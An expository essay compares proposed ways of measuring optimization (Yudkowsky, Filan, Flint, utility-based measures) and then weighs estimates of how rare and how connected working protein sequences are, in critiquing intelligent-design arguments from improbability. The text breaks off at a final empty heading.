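A fair measure doesn't help if someone chooses the target to fit the outcome. The jumbled string of thirty coin flips is a perfect success under a ranking that puts it first. Hanson commented on *Optimization* that one can explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preference. This applies even to a rock. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* suggests that a rock's highest preference is to sit still, or to roll if bumped, and that it satisfies this preference perfectly.

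Hanson noted that this causes surprisingly little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky explained why with the principle of minimum message length, a version of the rule that simpler explanations are better. Imagine sending someone a record of what happened. The sender may state a hypothesis first and then describe the events in a code that is short if the hypothesis is right:

total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data, given the hypothesis

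A hypothesis is worth stating only if it shortens the total message. Sending the results of thirty coin flips directly takes 30 bits. Claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string makes the message longer, because the sender still needs 30 bits to specify the string and a few more to mention the mind.

If the same string comes up in each of the next nine sets of thirty flips, the plain record of all ten sets takes 300 bits. If it takes 20 bits to state that something keeps producing one string, and 30 to specify the string, the new message takes 50. The supposed preference is now useful because it shortens the description of the observations that came after the first.

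Yudkowsky says in *Measuring Optimization Power* that, for a single problem, describing the goal may take about as long as describing the result. But most of what people call optimizers keep the same preferences across many observations. Optimizers of the same kind also tend to have similar preferences, so knowing what some humans want helps predict what another will want.

Repetition is not enough to justify talk of goals. Suppose a chess program plays a hundred games. A code that treats wins, draws and losses as equally likely needs 158 bits to list the results. If the sender first states that the program is trying to win and succeeds 97 percent of the time, with the rest split evenly between draws and losses, the list needs 22 bits on average. That saves 136 bits, minus the length of the statement. But stating the percentages alone saves just as much without mentioning a goal. Mentioning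 the goal becomes useful when it also helps predict something else, such as a good reply to an opening the program has never seen.

He accepts that the criterion depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a machine with moving parts, without mentioning what the human wanted. A commenter on Daniel Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* concluded from similar considerations that optimizers exist only in the minds of those who watch them. The commenter compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which also appear, grow, move along a gradient, divide and disappear. Few people feel sorry for bubbles, because the physics is familiar. Filan disagreed, replying that he can understand an optimization algorithm down to the physical level and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

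### Crystals, lids and livers

Some things occupy tiny regions of configuration space although nobody would call them optimized. In table salt, for example, sodium and chloride ions alternate. Fifty ions of each kind can fill a hundred places in about 10²⁹ ways, and only two of these alternate perfectly. If every arrangement counts equally, this speck of salt has about 95 bits of optimization, and a visible grain, with around 10¹⁸ ions, has far more.

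Counting every arrangement equally is the wrong measure for salt. An arrangement with energy E at temperature T has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant. Because opposite charges attract, swapping two oppositely charged ions takes far more energy than heat at room temperature normally provides. Under these weights a small crystal is almost certain to alternate, so it scores close to zero bits. Thirty heads from a two-headed coin also score zero if the measure uses that coin's probabilities.

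But natural selection and car factories are physical processes too, so if the measure includes everything that actually happens, rabbits and Corollas score almost nothing. "Improbable" then has the second of Wein's two meanings, improbable under any natural process. A measure that includes crystallization but excludes selection requires a criterion for which processes count as optimization.

One common idea is that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan offers the lid of a water bottle as a counterexample. Without the lid, the water would probably spill or evaporate, but the lid is only a rigid object that some optimizer designed to keep water in.

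He concedes that Yudkowsky's version already excludes the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "something that wants the water to stay in". But he is uneasy about relying on this comparison, because he thinks a program should still count as an optimizer if it pursues its goal badly, in complicated ways that anyone with its source code can predict.

Filan's other example is his liver. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would leave him much richer. So if we compare what happens with and without the liver, it counts as optimizing his bank balance. This example is harder to dismiss because the liver is too complex for the reply about simple objects to apply. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps digestion.

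A commenter proposed that such things are downstream of an optimizer, as lids are downstream of their designers. Filan answered that this would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another suggestion was that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so health is a better candidate for the liver's goal. But the commenter admitted that, without a penalty for complicated goals, this reasoning would imply that every object maximizes its own exact physical effects.

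Filan later found that the comparison fails in the other direction too. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows from an argument about moral responsibility. In its usual form, Alice decides to kill Bob and does so, unaware that someone would have made her do it if she had decided otherwise. She could not have avoided killing him, but she still seems responsible. Likewise, suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees while a second one waits to take over if it fails. The first thermostat is controlling the temperature, even though removing it would not change the temperature.

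Filan concludes that a good definition of optimization should refer to how a system works inside. He can tell that gradient ascent is optimization because each step of the procedure improves the score a little. He worried that people might train a neural network that had begun to optimize for something by itself, and he wanted a test that didn't require running the network. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that met this standard.

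### A ball in a bowl

Alex Flint, another AI researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 based on how a system moves. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a much larger set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction. A rock lying in a field is not an optimizing system, since it stays wherever someone puts it and so has no target smaller than the whole space.

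| System | Where it tends to go | After a disturbance | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | The lowest point, from anywhere inside the rim | Rolls back | Yes |
| Salt crystal growing in brine | A regular lattice, from countless positions of the ions | Fills in a chipped corner | Yes |
| Dry salt crystal on a shelf | Nowhere | Stays chipped | No |
| Bottle of water with a lid | Nowhere | Spilled water stays outside | No |
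| Parked car | Nowhere | Stays dented | No |
| Car with a driver going home | The driver's house, from anywhere in town | Takes another road | Yes |
| Car factory with its staff | Finished cars, from many layouts of the parts | Staff replace the faulty part | Yes |

The definition handles the lid well. It also distinguishes a car from whatever made it, as Yudkowsky does when he calls the Corolla optimized without calling it an optimizer. A parked car is not an optimizing system, but its existence is evidence that an optimizing system produced it.

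Most proposed definitions also count the ball and the growing crystal, which are less welcome members of the class, because each has an attractor, a small region that it settles into from many starting points. *Defining optimization*, a reference page from a group working on the mathematics of agency, accepts this result and treats agents as the more interesting members. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* suggests comparing systems by robustness, which is greater when the basin is larger and disturbances matter less. A ball knocked over the rim does not come back, whereas a driver can recover from a wrong turn, a closed bridge or a flat tyre.

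Flint's definition still needs a measure, because it requires the target to be small. If the bowl's rim has a radius of 10 centimetres and the ball always comes to rest within 1 centimetre of the centre, the target is a hundredth of the area, or 6.6 bits. But this measure counts only the position of the ball. The ball comes to rest because friction turns its energy into heat, which leaves the atoms of the bowl more disordered. A measure that counted the arrangements of all those atoms would not show the whole system moving into a smaller region.

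Yudkowsky makes the same point about the switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position pushes one bit of entropy somewhere else, for example by sending a photon of waste heat into space. People care about the switch and not about the photon, so by their preferences things have improved. If they cared equally about every variable, he says, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization. A related difficulty in *Defining optimization* is that in many physical systems every history eventually spreads over the whole space of states, so optimization in them can only be temporary.

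The choice of variables can even turn a tiny target into one that fills almost the entire space. A wet bottle cap left in the sun dries however much water it held, and it dries again if someone rewets it. "None" is a tiny target among the possible amounts of water in the cap. But if the space consists of the possible positions of the water molecules, the target is almost all of it, because nearly all of those positions have the water spread through the air.

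### Variation is not uniform

In biology, treating every form as equally likely gives the wrong probabilities even without selection. Mutations alter genes, and a body or a molecule develops from those genes. If many genotypes lead to one form and few lead to another, random mutation will produce the first form far more often, even if each genotype is equally likely.

A toy organism shows how large the effect can be. Its genome has 21 binary digits and its body has 20, with 10 on the left and 10 on the right. If the first digit of the genome is 0, each of the other 20 specifies one digit of the body. If the first digit is 1, the next 10 specify the left side, development copies them in mirror image onto the right, and the last 10 have no effect.

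Of the roughly one million possible bodies, 1,024 are symmetric. If every body counts equally, symmetry is a 1-in-1,024 target, worth 10 bits. But half of all genomes use the copying instruction, so a random genome produces a symmetric body slightly more than half the time. If every genome counts equally, then, symmetry is worth only about one bit. There are 1,025 genomes for each symmetric body and one for each asymmetric body.

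Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 that real organisms have a bias of this kind. Symmetric and repetitive structures need less information to specify, so mutations should find them more often. They drew on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest description, and predicted an upper limit of the form

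probability of a form ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K is an estimate of the form's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on how genes map to forms. If a were 1, each additional bit of complexity would halve the limit.

They tested this on protein complexes, which consist of several protein molecules bound together, on the shapes into which RNA strands fold, and on a model of a gene network. All three showed the expected bias towards simple forms. The protein complexes are weaker evidence about mutation than the other two, because selection may also have favoured symmetric complexes. For RNA and the gene network, one can generate genotypes or parameters at random and see what they produce without selection. Simpler forms also tended to survive mutation better.

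Because of this bias, counting finished forms can greatly overstate how improbable a symmetric or repetitive one is. Dembski's calculation for the flagellum makes a simple version of this mistake. He got 775 bits by drawing all five copies of each protein separately, but a cell that has the gene for a protein can make many copies of it. If one draw settled all five copies, there would be 50 draws instead of 250, and the same arithmetic would give 155 bits, well below his threshold.

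The numbers for living things may still be large. In the toy organism, an asymmetric body measures 21 bits, one more than under equal counting. A bias towards forms with short descriptions does not help produce a form that needs a long one, and the upper limit implies that mutation will rarely produce it. Machinery with many different parts is still improbable under this more realistic measure. Researchers have proposed a similar bias towards simplicity in neural networks.

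### Stating a default distribution

The obvious fix is to stop counting all outcomes equally and use an explicit probability distribution for what would happen otherwise. mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reviewed several measures that can use such a distribution. The hope was to give optimization a standard unit with useful properties, as Claude Shannon had done for information, which had been a vague idea before then.

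*Optimisation Measures*, which followed in August 2023, sets this up with two distributions. The default p describes what happens if nobody optimizes, and pₐ describes what happens if an agent takes action a. Yudkowsky's measure then becomes an average:

bits = the average, over outcomes x drawn from pₐ, of log₂(1 / p(at least as good as x))

His original formula is the case in which p gives all outcomes equal weight. In the new form, a salt crystal and a two-headed coin get low scores if p describes them correctly.

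The post lists six formal requirements for a measure that uses utilities instead of ranks. Its score should

- change continuously when the probabilities or utilities do,
- stay the same if someone multiplies all utilities by a positive constant,
- stay the same if someone adds a constant to them,
- be zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged,
- be higher for an action with higher expected utility, and
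- be an average of scores for individual outcomes.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not weird, so that it offers something expected utility does not.

The post proves that a measure meets the first six only if it is expected utility on some chosen scale, with zero set at the default. One example is

(expected utility with the action − expected utility by default) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

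where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed reference outcomes. This is like choosing the freezing and boiling points of water to define a temperature scale. The result does not strictly exclude an interesting measure, since someone might find a clever way to set the scale, but the post treats it as fairly strong evidence that the seventh requirement conflicts with the others.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. Suppose three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely if nothing is done. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A gamble that gives the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome otherwise has a lower expected utility, 2, but scores higher, at 0.79 bits. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits, although it should score zero. The score also jumps when a slightly worse outcome becomes exactly as good as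 the one achieved, because that outcome then counts as part of the target.

A modified version weights each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst one. With the same three outcomes, achieving the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding a disaster with a utility of −1,000 to the list raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though the disaster has no chance of happening. In 2012, Alex Altair proposed dividing the change in expected utility by its current size, but the result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale.

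Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the sixth requirement. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals, and credits the agent with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An AI that surrounds a star with machinery to stop a coin from landing heads gets no extra credit for the machinery. The post measures disturbance using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions.

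If a switch is equally likely to be right or wrong by default, Garrabrant's measure gives 0.74 bits to an agent that gets it right 90 percent of the time, 2.3 bits to one that gets it right 99 percent of the time, and infinitely many to one that never fails. Yudkowsky's averages for these agents are 0.9, 0.99 and 1 bit. Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five formal requirements, but it assigns no score to a single outcome. That makes it hard to use in the argument from size, which usually starts from one car or one kind of organism, without any information about how often the process that made it would have failed.

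Some readers questioned the requirements themselves. One asked why getting an ordinary job should take more optimization than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, just because the job pays better. This reader wanted the measure to track difficulty, whereas the fifth requirement makes it track desirability. Another thought that optimization in general has nothing to do with utility functions and that maximizing one is a special case. Rankings also pose a problem for combining scores from different times. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers numbering the states from worst to best, but finds this as unjustified as using equal probabilities to represent complete ignorance.

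*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* instead defines optimization as shortening the description of a system's state in a particular code. The code is based on a model that gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An efficient code for that model describes each outcome in a constant number of bits minus its utility, so shortening the average description is the same as raising the average utility. With four outcomes of utility 3, 2, 1 and 1, the descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If all four are actually equally likely, the average is 2.25 bits, and an agent that always achieves the best outcome reduces it to 1. This 1.25-bit reduction still depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the code already contains the agent's goals.

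*Defining optimization* reports that researchers on agency have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and mostly rely on recognizing such systems when they see them. The argument from size does not need such a definition if both sides agree on a default distribution under which the object is too improbable to be an accident. For a protein, that distribution depends on which sequences mutation produces, so counting all sequences equally is only a first approximation.

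## How rare and how connected working proteins are

Proteins are the best natural objects for testing the argument, because researchers can make sequences that no organism has ever carried and find out whether they work. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so nobody will ever sample much of the space. Currin, Swainston and colleagues (2014), in *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, point out that a collection of proteins as heavy as the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ different sequences.

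Researchers estimate the fraction of possible proteins that work from small samples. Some make random sequences and look for useful ones. Others damage a natural protein and extrapolate from how much damage it can take. Their estimates range from about 1 in 10⁸ to less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, and intelligent-design writers and their critics tend to rely on opposite ends of that range.

### Random libraries

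In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids and attached to the messenger RNA that encoded it. They passed the proteins over a column containing ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and kept the ones that stuck. They then used the attached RNA to copy those proteins and repeated the process.

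After eight rounds of selection, 6.2 percent of the library stuck to the column, according to *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem 2001). The selection yielded four ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random sequences of the length tested can bind ATP, which corresponds to about 37 bits. With further mutation and selection they obtained a protein that bound ATP tightly and other nucleotides at least a thousand times more weakly.

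Brem noticed that the early binders seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so proteins that bind ATP on their own might be rarer than the estimated 1 in 10¹¹. Chaput and Szostak report in *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability* that the improved protein was too insoluble for them to study its physical properties. It also needed high concentrations of its binding partner to stay folded, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*.

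Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, makes the more basic objection that binding to a molecule takes far less precision than the work of most enzymes, which have to hold a molecule in position and alter it at a particular point. He makes the same objection to a 2019 experiment by Knopp and colleagues, in which about 1 in 10⁸ random chains of 50 amino acids lodged in a cell's membrane and blocked the uptake of an antibiotic. Doing this mostly requires enough water-repelling amino acids. He adds that no random library has produced a protein with a very demanding function.

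This is a fair objection to using the ATP figure for enzymes in general. But a library of 10¹² sequences cannot be expected to contain anything much rarer than 1 in 10¹², so finding no enzyme in it is consistent with a frequency of either 1 in 10¹⁴ or 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

Chains that fold at least roughly may be common. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Natural protein sequences are more intrinsically disordered than random sequences*, ran prediction software on 10,000 natural and 10,000 random sequences of 60 amino acids. The software predicted an unbroken structured region of 55 or more amino acids in 58 of the natural sequences and in 55 of the random ones with the same overall composition. But when they simulated the predicted structures of three natural and two random sequences, none kept its shape. They suspect that the predicted structures were inaccurate and that the software misclassifies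 compact but loose globules as properly folded proteins.

### Damaging an enzyme

Douglas Axe's much lower figure, published in 2004, comes from TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Stephen Meyer, another intelligent-design writer, made it central to an argument for design. Dembski cited it in his expert report for the 2005 Dover trial over teaching intelligent design, as evidence that Darwinian evolution cannot explain working proteins.

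*Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critique on the website Panda's Thumb, describes the experiment. Axe studied one part of the enzyme, a domain of 153 amino acids. He first weakened it because he expected the natural enzyme to be so stable that many harmful changes would go unnoticed. The weakened version differed from the natural one at 22 percent of positions and worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C. He then randomized four groups of ten amino acids, roughly keeping the natural pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones. Finally, he grew bacteria carrying the resulting variants on a low dose of ampicillin and counted the colonies.

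In two of the groups, about 3 variants in 10,000 still worked. In another, 1 in 100,000 did. The remaining group yielded no working variants, which put its rate below about 2 in 100,000. Axe averaged these results and got a tolerance of 0.38 per position, as if 38 percent of the amino acids he allowed at each position were acceptable. For the whole domain, that gives

0.38¹⁵³ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴.

The estimate of 1 in 10⁶⁴ covers only sequences that already have the right pattern. Only about 1 in 10³³ sequences has that pattern, so the critique puts the share of all sequences that form this particular working domain at 1 in 10⁹⁷. Axe's best-known figure, 1 in 10⁷⁷, is less extreme because it is meant to include any fold that could do the same job.

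Raising a number to the 153rd power magnifies small differences in that number. The two most tolerant groups alone would give a tolerance of 0.44 and a frequency of 1 in 10⁵⁴, while the group with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a tolerance of 0.32 and a frequency of about 1 in 10⁷⁶. The estimate varies by about 22 orders of magnitude depending on which part of the domain one extrapolates from.

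The critique's main objection is that Axe chose a variant that almost any change would disable. The natural enzyme tolerates many more changes, so he measured a much smaller set of working sequences than the one around the natural enzyme. Other enzymes with related structures enlarge that set further, and Axe did not count unrelated families of β-lactamases.

The last point applies more to the figure of 10⁹⁷ than to 10⁷⁷, which includes an estimated allowance for other folds. Axe's use of a weak enzyme is also more defensible than the critique suggests if the aim is to count sequences. Many more working sequences are probably barely stable than very stable, so a barely stable enzyme may resemble the typical one. But it is a poor guide to what evolution can do, because selection can favour a more stable version first, and further changes can then use up the extra stability.

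Similar experiments on other proteins have given very different estimates. The critique cites 1 in 10⁶³ for the λ repressor, a virus protein of 92 amino acids that binds DNA, and 1 in 10²⁴ for chorismate mutase, an enzyme of 93 amino acids. These estimates differ by 39 orders of magnitude even though the proteins are almost the same length, so a figure for one protein cannot be applied to proteins in general.

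The library and damage experiments had different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. Keefe and Szostak counted sequences of any shape that bind one molecule. Axe started from an enzyme that performs a chemical reaction and estimated how many sequences could do the same. As conceded in the critique, Keefe and Szostak's approach may count activities that no organism could use, and Axe's depends on assumptions about a single protein family.

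### Miller's estimate from stability

In December 2025, the journal *PLOS ONE* published Brian Miller's new method for calculating how rare working proteins are. Miller works at the Biologic Institute, an intelligent-design research organization where Axe also worked. His method, which he calls PRISM, uses data on how quickly proteins fail as changes accumulate.

For the whole of TEM-1 β-lactamase, which has 263 amino acids, he used an experiment by Bershtein and colleagues from 2006. They measured what share of variants still worked after n random amino acid changes, and Miller fitted the curve

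P(n) = e^(−0.104n − 0.019n²).

The curve includes a squared term because changes do more harm together than separately. According to the curve, 19 percent of variants work after 7 changes and about 0.6 percent after 14, where the data end.

Miller then looked for the distance at which working sequences become too rare for any blind search to find. In other trials, Bershtein and colleagues removed the failed variants after each round, and the share of further changes that the survivors tolerated fell towards a third. If every change after the seventh leaves only a third of the variants working, the working share drops to 1 in 10⁴⁰ after 89 changes. To be cautious, Miller moved the boundary out to 150 changes, or 57 percent of the enzyme's sequence, and treated everything beyond it as having no working sequences.

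Sequences within 150 changes of TEM-1 make up about 1 in 10⁷⁴ of the space. Miller estimates that no more than (1/3)¹⁵⁰ of these, or about 10⁻⁷², work. Multiplying the two fractions gives 10⁻¹⁴⁶, a target of 485 bits. Using a tolerance of one half instead of one third gives 10⁻¹¹⁹. His main estimates for two other proteins are 10⁻¹³² for a jellyfish's green fluorescent protein and 10⁻¹⁴¹ for a bacterial enzyme called HisA.

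When less data is available, he takes the share of single changes that reduce a protein's stability little or not at all, and raises it to the power of the protein's length. For 16 natural proteins, the results range from 10⁻¹⁷ for a protein of 59 amino acids, under his looser criterion, to 10⁻¹⁷¹ for a protein of 332, under the stricter one.

The calculation for TEM-1 assumes that working sequences cluster around the known protein and leaves out any clusters elsewhere. *Expanding the β‐Lactamase Family in the Human Microbiome* grouped known β-lactamases by similarity, which split one of their four classes in two. *One origin for metallo-β-lactamase activity, or two?* could not determine whether the ability to break down β-lactam antibiotics arose once or twice within that class.

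Miller replies that unrelated proteins with the same function are few, often ten kinds or fewer, in both bacteria and animals. If the space were full of such clusters, he argues, bacteria should have found many more, since they have had far more tries. But a bacterium that already has a working enzyme gains little from a second kind, so the number of solutions found may be much smaller than the number that exist. Ferrada and Wagner (2010), in *Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space*, surveyed 1,343 enzyme functions and found that 14 percent have more than one known structure. DNA polymerase, which copies DNA, has 14 known structures. Ferrada and Wagner expect these counts to rise as researchers describe more proteins.

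However, more clusters would not by themselves change Miller's conclusion. Even if regions like the one around TEM-1 filled the whole space, only 1 sequence in 10⁷² would work. The estimate depends much more on the tolerance of one third, which he applies to 150 changes although his survival data end at 14. With a tolerance of two thirds, which some studies report, about 1 sequence in 10²⁶ inside the region would work. Miller thinks such high values come from proteins that still have stability to spare, and he cites studies of heavily changed proteins with tolerances of a quarter or less. That is plausible, but he also says that nobody has determined for any protein how the harmful interactions develop far from the starting sequence.

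Miller considers his agreement with Axe strong support for the method, since a tolerance of one third over 150 amino acids gives 1 in 10⁷², close to Axe's 1 in 10⁷⁷. This is weak support, because both men raised a tolerance of roughly a third to a power of about 150. Miller's figure is also a share of one region of the space, while Axe's is a share of the whole space.

Miller's comparison with Tian and Best is a better test. In 2017 they used a computer model to estimate what fraction of sequences fold into each of ten structures. For eight structures, their estimates were close to or below Miller's upper limits. For the other two, they got 10⁻³⁸ and 10⁻³⁹, far above his supposed upper limit of 10⁻⁵¹. Miller answers that these two proteins have simpler functions and require another of his formulas, but that formula gives about 10⁻⁴³, which is still too low to be an upper limit.

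### How many sequences life could have tried

Miller estimates that organisms have produced at most about 10³⁸ variants of a protein in the history of the Earth. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, give a wider range. For the upper limit they assume that every bacterial gene is unique and changes into a completely new one every year:

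10³⁰ cells × 10⁴ genes × 4 × 10⁹ years = 4 × 10⁴³ sequences.

Their lower limit is 4 × 10²¹, based on a billion species with a thousand sequences each over the same period. They say they assume only one sequence per species changes each year, but that would give 4 × 10¹⁸.

The table compares the estimates with Miller's 10³⁸ tries.

| Function or protein | Amino acids | Method | One sequence in | Bits | Expected hits in 10³⁸ tries |
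|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an antibiotic's uptake | 50 | Random library | 10⁸ | 27 | 10³⁰ |
| Binding ATP | 80 | Random library | 10¹¹ | 37 | 10²⁷ |
| Chorismate mutase | 93 | Damage | 10²⁴ | 80 | 10¹⁴ |
| λ repressor | 92 | Damage | 10⁶³ | 209 | 10⁻²⁵ |
| β-lactamase domain, any fold | 153 | Damage | 10⁷⁷ | 256 | 10⁻³⁹ |
| β-lactamase, one cluster | 263 | Miller's method | 10¹⁴⁶ | 485 | 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

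Blind search could have found simple enzymes many times over if chorismate mutase is typical of them, but would almost certainly have found none if β-lactamase is. The figures in the last column are based on treating each try as a new random sequence. Most new genes are slightly altered copies of old ones, so real tries are concentrated around sequences that already work.

Dryden and colleagues think the mistake is in the figure of 10¹³⁰. Many proteins consist of domains of only about 50 amino acids, which reduces the space to 10⁶⁵. They also argue that the exact amino acid doesn't matter at most positions. If it matters only whether each amino acid attracts or repels water, a chain of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, distinct versions. If, in addition, only the 33 or so positions on the surface matter, there are about 10¹⁰. They conclude that life may have explored all the functionally distinct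 sequences, and that if evolution started again it would arrive at similar proteins.

Some of their claims are too generous even by their own figures. For example, they count chains of 100 amino acids of three types as fully explored at the upper limit, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ such chains, some ten thousand times the limit. Currin and colleagues, by contrast, think evolution clearly cannot have tried every sequence that might have a function.

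The disagreement is about whether amino acids of the same type are interchangeable. They may be nearly interchangeable for forming a rough fold, but Axe's experiment is evidence that they aren't for making a working enzyme. His variants kept the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids, so most should have worked if only that pattern mattered. Even in the most tolerant groups, only about 3 in 10,000 did. Axe used a weakened enzyme, which exaggerates the effect, but probably not by enough to make it plausible that life has tried everything.

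### What connected paths require

Proteins as rare as Miller estimates could still evolve from other working proteins. He says that anyone explaining their origin should look for ancestors in the same region of the space, and for a continuous path of working sequences from those ancestors to the proteins. This is essentially Maynard Smith's condition that working proteins form a connected network.

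In *A percolation theory analysis of continuous functional paths in protein sequence space*, Miller (2024) asks how dense working sequences have to be for such paths to exist. Percolation theory studies when randomly filled sites in a lattice join into long chains. As a rough rule, the filled share has to exceed about 1/z, where z is the number of neighbours each site has, so each sequence needs about one working neighbour on average.

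A change of one DNA letter can turn an amino acid into only about 7.5 of the other 19 on average, by Miller's figures. A domain of 153 amino acids therefore has about 1,150 neighbours, and the threshold is about 0.00087. Miller checked the rule in small artificial spaces. For chains of ten positions and seven kinds of amino acid, the rule predicts a threshold of 1.7 percent, and long paths appeared about 0.2 percentage points above that. The change was abrupt, with every cluster containing either fewer than 300 sequences or more than 500,000.

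He then divides the threshold by the overall frequency of working sequences. For Axe's domain, the result is

0.00087 / 10⁻⁷⁷ ≈ 10⁷⁴,

so working sequences have to be about 10⁷⁴ times as dense along a path as they are in the space overall. Even for binding ATP the ratio is about 10⁹.

Currin and colleagues are mistaken in writing that a frequency of 1 in 10¹¹ implies that single changes connect all the working sequences. If working sequences were scattered at random at that frequency, nearly every one would be isolated. An 80-residue protein has only 1,520 neighbours even if any amino acid can replace any other, so only about one working protein in 66 million would have a working neighbour.

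But the ratio only measures how much clustering evolution needs, and that clustering exists around known proteins. TEM-1 has about 2,000 neighbours, so by Miller's rule the threshold is 1 in 2,000. The tolerance in his own calculation is a third, so a typical variant has some 650 working neighbours. That tolerance makes working sequences extremely rare when it is multiplied over 150 positions, but they are still very well connected because it applies only once to a single step.

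Miller's survival curve illustrates the difference. On that curve, 0.07 percent of variants still work after 17 random changes, barely above the threshold. Yet nearly half of those working variants would survive an eighteenth change. Natural selection removes the failures along the way, so the second figure, not the first, applies to an evolving population.

Evolution has greatly changed the sequences of β-lactamases. *Hinge-shift mechanism as a protein design principle for the evolution of β-lactamases* discusses enzymes that researchers rebuilt from the probable sequences of ancient ancestors. One, from about two billion years ago, shares only half its amino acids with TEM-1 but has the same fold and breaks down penicillin and some modern antibiotics. *De novo active sites for resurrected Precambrian enzymes* describes several other rebuilt ancestors that also differ widely in sequence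 but are stable and active. Nobody can conclude from these ancestors alone that every intermediate sequence on the family tree worked.

Miller accepts that dense regions exist, and he concludes that some proteins are highly optimized for acquiring new functions while keeping their structure. But he doubts that working paths run freely between distinct proteins. In a 2017 study, Buchholz and colleagues thought that a single cluster probably connects all the members of a protein superfamily. Miller criticizes the study for ignoring the threshold.

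Ferrada and Wagner offer indirect evidence of how proteins might reach new functions. They mapped more than 30,000 natural enzymes and found that different neighbourhoods of design space contain different functions. A protein that drifts while keeping its own function would therefore come near new functions that it could not have reached from its starting point. But their sample contains only proteins that evolved, so it cannot show how common dead ends are.

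### Measured landscapes

The most complete test of connectedness so far covers a very small part of one enzyme. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), which bacteria need for their metabolism and the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They edited the gene in *E. coli* and measured how well the bacteria grew with the drug present. As *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* explains, they varied nine DNA letters that encode three adjacent amino acids in the enzyme's active site. There are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible versions, and they measured nearly all of them.

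They found 514 peaks, so a population that can only move uphill could get stuck in hundreds of places. Yet many uphill paths led to the highest peaks. About three quarters of the strains had a feasible route to antibiotic resistance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023). Different peaks could be reached from many of the same starting points, so which peak a population reached depended heavily on chance. *How far can you go?* describes a similar result for DHFR from D'Costa and colleagues. Changes interacted extensively, but a population could reach the highest peak from most starting sequences.

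This counts against the idea that rugged landscapes generally trap evolution. It is weaker evidence against Miller, because the map covers an area where working sequences are common. *How far can you go?* reports 17,774 viable strains, or 6.8 percent. Each version has 27 neighbours, three for each of the nine letters, so Miller's rule gives a threshold of 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent. Since 6.8 percent is above that threshold, long paths would be likely here even if the viable versions were scattered at random. The map also leaves the rest of the enzyme unchanged and cannot show whether DHFR could turn into something else.

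Models can cover larger changes. In 2022, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert studied models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein complexes, and gave each resulting shape a random fitness. They found that evolution could reach the fittest shape from almost any other without losing fitness along the way. This is possible because many sequences produce the same shape and form large connected networks, so a population can move through a network at constant fitness until a mutation leads to a fitter shape.

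Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) show in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* that the number of peaks in such landscapes depends on the sizes of these networks and on how many other shapes each one borders. If fitness is random, a network that borders 99 other shapes has a 1 percent chance of being a peak, because its shape must be the fittest of the hundred. A network that borders only one other shape has a 50 percent chance.

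Even in these models, populations do not always reach the highest fitness. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares folding under different rules for which RNA letters can pair. With the natural rules, on average more than 80 percent of simulated populations reached the highest fitness, but far fewer did under some of the alternatives. These models assign fitness to whole shapes, so they reveal little about how precisely an enzyme has to place the few amino acids that do its chemistry, which is the main subject of Miller's doubts.

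### The measurement that would decide

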